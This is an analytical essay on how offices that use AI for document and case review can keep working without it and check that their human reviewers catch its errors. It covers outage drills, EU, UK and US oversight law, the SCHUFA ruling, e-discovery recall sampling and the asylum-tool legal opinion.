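For years, hospitals have practised working without their software. The SAFER Guides, a set of US government checklists for electronic health records, have recommended keeping enough paper forms for at least eight hours of inpatient care and holding an unannounced drill at least once a year. When the system is running again, staff enter their paper records into it.

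Long outages are common enough to plan for. Sittig, Gonzalez and Singh (2014), in *Contingency planning for electronic health record-based care continuity*, surveyed 50 US healthcare institutions. Of these, 96% reported at least one unplanned outage in the previous three years, and 70% reported one lasting more than eight hours.

Written procedures often failed in practice. *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2018) found 76 reports of safety problems during outages. Staff either had no outage procedure or didn't follow it in 46% of them, and carried it out successfully in only 28%. Many problems involved identifying patients or passing on information. People file these reports when something goes wrong, so the figures probably overstate how often procedures fail.

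A later study by Larsen and colleagues, *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2019), found that laboratory results took 62% longer on average during outages at two hospitals. The paper records were so incomplete that even this delay was hard to measure.

A document office has some advantages over a hospital. It can usually postpone a case, and it normally still has the files when the AI is unavailable. But a hospital knows at once that its records are down, while an office may use a faulty AI for weeks without noticing. The hospital findings apply best to record keeping. The office should keep a blank checklist for each type of case, with spaces for the case number, the page that supports each answer, and whether the reviewer has seen any AI output. When the AI is back in use, staff should mark the decisions made without it as unaided so that later audits don't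 count them as the AI's work.

The drill below is for a team with 400 new cases a day, a 10% reserve and a measured unaided recall of 60%. It lasts two days, and the organisers mix 50 closed files with known defects into the queue.

| Measure | Pass mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time to switch | Every reviewer is working from original documents, with AI output hidden, within one hour | Each lost hour costs about 40 cases |
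| Unaided recall | Reviewers catch at least 25 of the 50 defective files | A team still at 60% passes 94% of the time, and one that has dropped to 40% passes 10% |
| Backlog | No more than 200 cases, cleared within five working days | A 10% reserve should achieve this |
| Records | Every decision is in the system under the right case number | Hospitals had trouble with identification and paper records |

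The first drill can be announced, but later ones shouldn't be, and the person who normally stops the AI should be absent from at least one. The AI can keep running, hidden from the reviewers, so that a supervisor can compare its output with their live decisions before they go out. This protects the people whose cases fall in the drill.

Each failure needs a different remedy. Switching is usually slow because the software can't hide the AI's output or because reviewers can't find the documents without it. If recall is low, reviewers need more unaided practice. If recall is good but the backlog is too large, the office needs a bigger reserve or a longer deadline, not faster reading.

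## What the law requires of human oversight and fallback

An office that ran such a drill would be doing more than most AI laws require. Under those laws, a person must usually be able to overrule the AI, and some also require that person to be competent. They seldom require evidence that the person catches the AI's mistakes, and hardly ever require that the office be able to carry on without the AI.

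The table compares seven texts. Three are European: the EU's AI Act, its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK's amended version of the GDPR. The other four are American. Memorandum M-25-21, from the White House budget office, governs federal agencies' use of AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. In 2025, Montana passed a law on its own government's use of AI. The 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights never had legal force, but it named "fallback" as a principle.

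| Text | Can a person override the AI? | Must that person be competent? | Must anyone show that the oversight works? | Must the work be able to continue without the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | No measured result required | No, but users must suspend a risky system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Usually, where it permits a fully automated decision | Only in guidance | No | No |
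| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, after a fully automated decision | Only in guidance | No | No |
| M-25-21, high-impact uses | Yes | Yes | Tests of the AI, but no catch rate | No, but it asks for a fail-safe where practicable |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Assessment, with no set measure | It recommends contingency plans |
| Montana's 2025 law | Yes | The reviewer must hold a responsible position | No | No |
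| 2022 Blueprint (never binding) | Yes | Yes | Yes, by assessing the human process | Yes, for people whose case the system gets wrong |

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the Act mainly governs how providers build high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on July 27, 2026. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers notice malfunctions, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching for evidence oneself. Awareness may not help much, since participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study knew that the AI was sometimes wrong and still missed most of its errors.

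The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for the institution using the system. The institution must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a look-back review if a fault goes unnoticed for a year, and the logs may not record what the AI showed each reviewer.

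The AI Act has no rule about how work gets done after an AI system is suspended. A court that suspended its AI would have complied with Article 26 even if its cases then waited for months or its clerks approved them without reading them, though other laws might forbid that. Article 15 mentions backup plans as one way for providers to make a system robust, which concerns the technology more than the staff. The Digital Operational Resilience Act does require EU banks and insurers to plan for continuity, and since January 2025 most of them have had to test their plans for IT disruption at least once a year. It doesn't cover courts or immigration offices.

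The Act requires providers to design the AI for human oversight and to state how accurate it is. But they can't know how many of its errors a particular court's clerks will catch, because that depends on the clerks' training and caseload. The court could measure this, but Article 26 doesn't require it to.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, including those in courts and asylum offices, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A court could therefore install a tool in November 2027 and use it for more than two and a half years before the duties applied.

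### Which document tools count as high-risk

The Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that they aren't binding, although national authorities are expected to follow them.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classes a court tool that drafts small-claims decisions or payment orders as high-risk, but not one that searches the evidence in a case and arranges events into a timeline. The Los Angeles tool would probably be high-risk if a European court used it, because it states whether each legal requirement is met. A tool that only found the relevant pages might not be high-risk, even though a reviewer can be misled just as badly if it misses a contradicting exhibit.

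The exemption is harder to defend for asylum. According to the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a tool that produces neutral summaries of interviews can be exempt because it performs only a preparatory task. It loses the exemption if it assesses credibility, suggests an outcome, adds things the applicant never said, or connects the applicant's statements to the legal rules. That list doesn't include omissions, although every summary leaves things out, as the British campaign group Open Rights Group objects in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026). The exemption could therefore free a tool from the oversight duties even when its most dangerous mistakes are omissions, which officials can't detect by reading the summary alone.

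There is a case for the exemption, since a summary doesn't tell the official what to decide, and heavy duties on every transcription or summary tool would discourage some useful ones. But this reasoning works best when officials still read the transcript, and the tools save time largely because officials read less of it.

### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The law firm TLT lists three exceptions, which apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, the person affected has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. Under the first two, that person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. If an institution has an employee approve each AI recommendation, its decisions may fall outside Article 22 altogether, depending on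 what "solely" means.

The main ruling is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the EU's Court of Justice considered credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA. A woman had been refused a loan, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that this rested on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if no one invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes.

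The ruling could matter to an office whose staff follow nearly every AI recommendation to refuse an application, because an applicant could argue that the AI had made the decision. But a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of this, since the AI may be right most of the time. The office could answer this argument much better if it had measured how often its staff catch the AI's errors.

Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities add that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. It is less clear how this applies to a summary, which doesn't recommend an outcome.

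The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi then reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the change. The existing text applies unless the EU adopts an amendment.

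The UK has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, UK organisations can generally make significant decisions by automation alone, provided they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as religion or political opinions, which often come up in asylum interviews.

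Under the UK Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act doesn't fully define the phrase, but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and it lets ministers specify what counts. Under the UK data regulator's long-standing guidance, a review must be active and more than a token gesture. An official who approves refusals without reading them should fail that test, but one who thinks hard about a summary that omits the crucial event would probably pass.

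### American rules

M-25-21, issued in April 2025, applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. Agencies must test such a system before using it, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. People affected should have access to timely human review and an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices, and must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless they grant a waiver.

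As in Europe, the effect of the rules depends largely on which tools an agency classifies as high-impact. An agency can argue that a tool falls outside this category because staff judgement, rather than an AI summary, is the principal basis for a decision. The health department, for example, classified almost none of its AI uses as high-impact.

The memorandum's 2024 predecessor had also required agencies to let people opt out of some AI-enabled decisions in favour of a human alternative, where practicable. M-25-21 dropped that requirement. Opt-outs would also have supported fallback, since an agency that must decide some cases without AI has to keep staff who can do so.

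The NIST framework comes closer to describing a fallback. It recommends making someone responsible for overriding, disengaging or deactivating a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. It also calls for contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party AI, and for organisations to assess their operators' proficiency and their oversight processes. But it sets no minimum result, so an office could follow it and still choose an easy test. The framework is also voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it.

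Several states now require human review of AI in government. Spatola cites a brief by the Center for Democracy and Technology that describes Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana as building frameworks from measures such as inventories, impact assessments and human review. Montana's law requires a person in a responsible position to review AI recommendations that could affect people's rights, and lets that person reject or change them.

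California's privacy regulations for businesses describe the reviewer in more detail. A significant decision counts as having human involvement only if someone knows how to interpret the AI's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from January 1, 2027. Decisions with human involvement fall outside those rules, much as they can fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, so businesses have a reason to overstate their reviewers' role.

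The 2022 Blueprint asked for more than any of these. Its fifth principle, "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback", said that people should be able to reach a human who could fix the problem when an automated system failed or made a mistake. Organisations were to keep that human process for as long as they used the system, train staff to resist automation bias, and assess how well the process worked. The principle was aimed more at individual complaints than at an office taking back its whole caseload. The White House removed the Blueprint from its website when the administration changed in January 2025.

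### What courts ask of parties who use AI to select documents

In litigation, courts mostly regulate the result of document review. A party whose software fails still owes its opponent the relevant documents, so it has to finish the search some other way or ask for more time. Unlike the AI laws, the duty to disclose therefore requires a fallback in practice, without judges needing to write a rule about it.

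American courts have accepted machine-assisted selection since 2012, when Judge Andrew Peck approved it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), he added that courts shouldn't hold it to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review. English courts followed in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016). England's business courts now expect parties to explain a decision not to use such software if they have more than 50,000 documents to review.

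A 2018 order in the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust litigation shows how a court can test human reviewers and software together. It called for an expert to review a random sample of 3,000 documents: 500 that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 that they had rejected, and 2,000 that the software had excluded before anyone read them. The expert was not to know which group a document came from or how anyone had coded it.

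Suppose reviewers marked 8,000 documents relevant and rejected 12,000, while the software excluded 80,000.

| Group | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant by reviewers | 8,000 | 450 of 500 | 7,200 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 12,000 | 25 of 500 | 600 |
| Excluded by the software | 80,000 | 20 of 2,000 | 800 |

The estimated recall is 7,200 out of 8,600, or about 84%. The table shows that the reviewers missed 600 relevant documents and the software missed 800. An elusion sample of the software's rejects would not have found the 600 that the reviewers missed.

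Under the order, recall of around 70% to 80% was consistent with an adequate review, but was not the only sign of one. The order also applied its validation procedure to purely manual reviews, so people working without software had to produce the same kind of evidence. That answers Peck's worry about a double standard.

These methods developed in disputes between well-funded opponents who had reason to look for each other's mistakes, but an asylum applicant or a debtor who never responds can't negotiate a sampling protocol.

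### The legal opinion on the Home Office's asylum tools

In Britain, three barristers have argued for a similar result under general public law. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* describes an 84-page opinion by Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, which Open Rights Group commissioned. It covers two tools, one that summarises asylum interviews and one that searches and summarises information about applicants' home countries. The barristers conclude that parts of the Home Office's use of these tools are likely to be unlawful.

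Officials don't tell applicants that AI is being used or show them the summaries. The barristers' firmest conclusion is that fairness requires both, particularly for the interview summary, because the applicant is well placed to correct it. Showing applicants the summary would also be one of the few practical ways to find omissions without re-reading every transcript. It would work only if applicants got the summary before the decision and in a language they understood. Many would also need a lawyer's help to see which missing details mattered.

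They also rely on the *Tameside* duty, which requires a public body to make reasonable inquiries before making a decision. They say the Home Office may have to investigate the tools' accuracy, effect on decisions and potential for bias, and whether something other than AI could save as much time. The department can cite its pilot, but the pilot didn't test whether officials notice faulty summaries, which is probably what a court would care about.

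Finally, an official who reads only the summary may overlook evidence that the law requires them to consider, or base the decision on a mistake of fact. These arguments depend more on the individual case. An applicant would have to show what was missing or wrong in the summary, which is difficult without seeing it.

The opinion isn't a judgment and was paid for by a group that campaigns against the tools, but one precedent gives it some support. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the police had breached their equality duty by failing to investigate whether their facial recognition software was biased. Officers checked each match before acting on it, but the court noted that people make mistakes too and didn't accept the check as a substitute for the investigation. The ruling was about equality law and facial recognition, so a court might not extend it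 to omissions from an interview summary.

### Whether regulators should demand catch rates

Spatola wants governments to test whether users can still detect an AI's failures after long exposure to it, and to monitor over-reliance once a system is in use. Green's proposal would go further by requiring agencies to show that their oversight works before they adopt a tool. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* raises a milder version of the same concern, quoting an expert who complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea", though he doesn't call for catch rates there.

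The opposing case comes mainly from lawmakers' concerns about compliance costs. When the EU postponed the high-risk duties, it also weakened a rule that organisations must ensure their staff understand AI, and they now have to take measures to support that understanding instead. The European Parliament and Council said that strict obligations didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The same argument would apply more strongly to measuring catch rates, which they weren't discussing, because that costs more than a training course.

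The time needed to measure a catch rate depends on the method. Measuring it to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 AI errors. If the AI is wrong on 5% of files, an office would have to re-read 2,000 files to find them, which would take 470 hours at 14.1 minutes each. At a 1% error rate, it would take 2,350 hours. Planting 100 errors would take only about seven hours of reviewers' time at the Los Angeles students' assisted pace, plus the time to prepare the errors. But an office could inflate its score by planting errors that are easy to catch.

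Small offices might be unable to get a useful estimate of the share of AI errors their staff catch, however much they spend. A tribunal with 500 cases a year and an AI that errs on 5% of them would have 25 AI errors a year. If its staff caught about half, the 95% interval for the catch rate would run from roughly 30% to 70%, even if the tribunal re-read every file. A regulator could pool results from similar tribunals, but the average would hide a tribunal whose staff caught few errors.

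More seriously, a minimum catch rate could favour the office that lets more errors through. Suppose a regulator required staff to catch 80% of the AI's errors. An office whose AI is wrong on 20% of files would pass if its staff caught 85% of the errors, even though 30 would get through in every 1,000 files. An office whose AI is wrong on 1% of files would fail if its staff caught half, with only five getting through. The regulator should therefore look first at how many errors of each serious kind get through, and then use the catch rate to find out why staff miss them. It would also need the office's results without the AI to judge whether withdrawing the AI would help.

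If public reports showed that a court's reviewers usually miss broken chains of title, a bulk filer would know which papers it could neglect with little risk of being caught. To avoid this, the court could give the detailed figures to its regulator and publish only the overall rate of wrongful decisions.

Requiring measurement seems most justified for large public bodies that make thousands of similar decisions about people who seldom challenge them. They have enough cases to produce a usable estimate, and 470 hours is little more than a quarter of one employee's year. For a small law firm whose opponents check its work, the same requirement would take up a far larger share of staff time and probably reveal less.
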